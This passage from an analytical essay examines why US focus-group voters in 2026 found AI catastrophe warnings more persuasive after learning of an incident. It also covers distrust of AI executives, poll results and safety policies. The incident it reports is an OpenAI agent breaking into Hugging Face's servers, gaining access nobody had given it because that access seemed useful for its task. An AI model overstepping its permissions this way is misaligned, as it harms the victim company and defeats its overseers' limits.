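| **Conservatives' reaction to it** | Not convinced | Found the danger plausible |

Most people in the August groups had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Fatimah (2026) had already reported it to an international audience in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its part.

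Some participants may have missed the story because they avoid frightening news. But it was about a company that few people outside the industry know, and early reports explained it in computer security terms. Participants reacted strongly once Engagious explained it plainly, so their ignorance was at least partly due to a lack of information.

### Why the executives may have failed to persuade

American voters have a low opinion of the people who run AI companies. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that Amodei's net rating, the share of voters who view him positively minus the share who view him negatively, was −33, and Altman's was −51. When asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none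 or were unsure.

This distrust has a reasoned basis. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that industries accused of causing harm usually ask for more evidence, whereas AI executives talk about future threats to draw attention away from the harm their products do now. The second reader in the earlier worked example had a similar suspicion.

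Distrust doesn't explain why liberals found the same executives fairly convincing. Party loyalty might, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down. But Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, so it would be odd for conservatives to reject him out of loyalty to Trump. Engagious put all three men in one script, and listeners may have trusted one and disliked another.

Trippenbach and colleagues had also found that warnings from authority figures made little difference. Judging by the focus groups, this may be because people understood the warnings but thought they were poor evidence.

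### What the incident told people

An incident is harder to dismiss as marketing than a prediction. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The suspicious reader might think such a break-in is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Learning of it would then raise his estimate of the danger from 5% to about 14%, even if he still ignores everything Altman says.

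The incident also surprised specialists. An investigator who studied it for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that examine AI risks, published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If it surprised someone who investigates AI risks professionally, ordinary listeners had good reason to reconsider.

The August groups may still have drawn the wrong lesson from the incident. They brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which machines turn on people. But according to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had said its models were only trying to solve the problem they had been set.

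In the incident, an AI gained access that nobody had given it because the access looked useful for its task. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts the same behaviour on a much larger scale. The incident therefore gives some support to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal, though it doesn't suggest that AI hates people. Breaking into a company's servers is still far from endangering humanity, and a listener could reasonably accept that AI is hard to control without accepting that it might kill everyone.

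It is also unclear which catastrophe the listeners came to believe in. Engagious' list of future dangers included people using AI to cause mass harm or gain control over others, as well as AI threatening humans on its own. Quinnipiac University found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. After hearing about the break-in, some of the August listeners may therefore have worried mainly about what criminals or a foreign government could do with such a system.

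### Is this evidence against psychological defence?

Conservatives were readier to believe in the danger in August than in July, even though the Hugging Face story made it sound closer and more real. If they had been in denial in July, they should have resisted the more frightening August script at least as much, because they had more to defend themselves against. The change fits missing evidence and distrust of the messenger better than a fixed refusal to believe.

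A weaker form of motivated reasoning is still possible. Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only when they can justify it. "These men are selling something" is a good justification for ignoring a warning from Altman, but not for dismissing a break-in that the victim has confirmed. Conservatives may have wanted to disbelieve both scripts but found an excuse for only one.

The groups also heard an optimistic script, which promised great improvements in health, food production and the economy. Someone who rejects warnings because they are unpleasant should welcome good news, but listeners didn't believe many of these claims either. They seem to have been sceptical of big predictions about AI in general. But Engagious wrote the optimistic script as the opposition's case, and an AI company might have written a better one. People could also disbelieve the promised benefits and still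 be unwilling to think about catastrophe.

The clearest hint of defensiveness came in July, in response to an argument unrelated to catastrophe. People who used AI weren't persuaded that it makes people dumber, because they didn't think it was making *them* dumber, but they readily believed that it might harm children's education and development. This resembles Kunda's caffeine study, in which the women most at risk if the claim was true were the hardest to convince. The distinction may also be sensible, since adults have already learned to read and reason and children haven't.

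None of this tests disavowal, because Engagious asked people what they thought during a single session and didn't measure whether they later did anything.

### Other explanations for the difference

The people who heard about the incident also heard a script that admitted the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point, which Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction warnings lack. The admission may also have disarmed critics, because speakers sound more honest when they raise an objection themselves. Either effect could have made the August script more persuasive even without new facts.

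The incident also made a better story than three executives' opinions, but vividness alone probably can't explain a large change. In Ward's experiment, stories about individual victims raised concern only slightly more than statistics did.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but did not publish the number of participants or their dial scores, so the size of the change is unclear. Suppose each of the four groups had ten members, so 20 conservatives heard each script, and six found catastrophe plausible in July and 12 in August. Even if rewriting the script made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. People in a focus group also influence one another once they start talking, so 20 participants provide less evidence than 20 separate interviews would.

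There was no control group either. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts, so the August groups may have been more worried about AI before they arrived. News about the incident in the intervening weeks is less likely to explain the difference, because most of the August participants had missed it.

Engagious also had a reason to find that the new script worked. The firm's *Swing Voter Project* page describes its business as testing and refining messages, and its report on AI presents a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The report doesn't name who paid for the research. The same people rewrote the August script and judged it a success. On the other hand, they hadn't expected to need a real incident. They had thought listeners would accept talk of catastrophe if the speaker first discussed harms those listeners already cared about, but that argument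 didn't convince conservatives in July.

Engagious still recommends starting with present-day harms. That may be good advice, but the firm didn't report testing a script that started with the incident instead.

### People who want safeguards without fearing catastrophe

In the July groups, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Under these policies, the federal Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and build a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis. The policies would also tighten controls on chip exports, let states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

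Larger surveys had similar results. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO. Respondents worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families, and wanted policymakers to protect them. In June, before the incident, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%.

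So a campaign for these policies may not have to convince anyone that AI could end the world. Support for a kill switch is also weak evidence that a person believes the warning, since they may want one as an ordinary precaution, like the emergency stop buttons in factories.

Conservatives and liberals had different doubts about whether safeguards would work. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea and distrusted bureaucracy, but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Some of the men also worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the rules, but some expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. The co/efficient poll suggests that such doubts are widespread, since 83% of voters didn't trust Congress to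 regulate AI responsibly.

Engagious doesn't report that the doubtful liberals played down the danger, although Witte's model would predict that they did. They may have done so later, once they were no longer in a group discussing how to make AI safe.

### What later polls add

Nobody seems to have published a larger experiment comparing executives' warnings with the Hugging Face incident, but later polls show that many conservatives accept that AI could be catastrophic. The Blaze reports that in the mid-September Politico poll, 61% of voters on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Voters on the two sides were equally likely to think this outcome almost certain.

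By then conservatives had heard both news of the incident and more warnings from inside the industry, so the poll can't show which had persuaded them. Some people on their own side were also calling for the federal government to step in. The Straits Times names Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, as one of them.

A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found belief that AI is dangerous alongside distrust of the industry. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, between 54% and 60% of Republicans in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. About three in five Republicans also said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' political committees. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, helped run the poll, and the words "could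 eventually" make the statement easy to agree with. Even so, these voters plainly don't need to trust AI executives to think AI is dangerous.

National opinion barely moved after the incident, but this could be consistent with the focus groups if few people learned what had happened. For example, if 30% of adults heard a clear account and it persuaded one in ten of them, the national figure would rise by three points, which a poll of 1,300 people could easily miss.

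A proper experiment would vary the message and the speaker separately. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to hear either a general warning or an account of the incident, and to hear it from Altman, a Hugging Face engineer or a conservative politician. If distrust is the main obstacle, changing the speaker should make the general warning much more convincing. If people mainly lack evidence, the incident should persuade them whoever describes it. The researchers could then give everyone the phone number of their representative in Congress and, with their permission, check a week later whether they had called.
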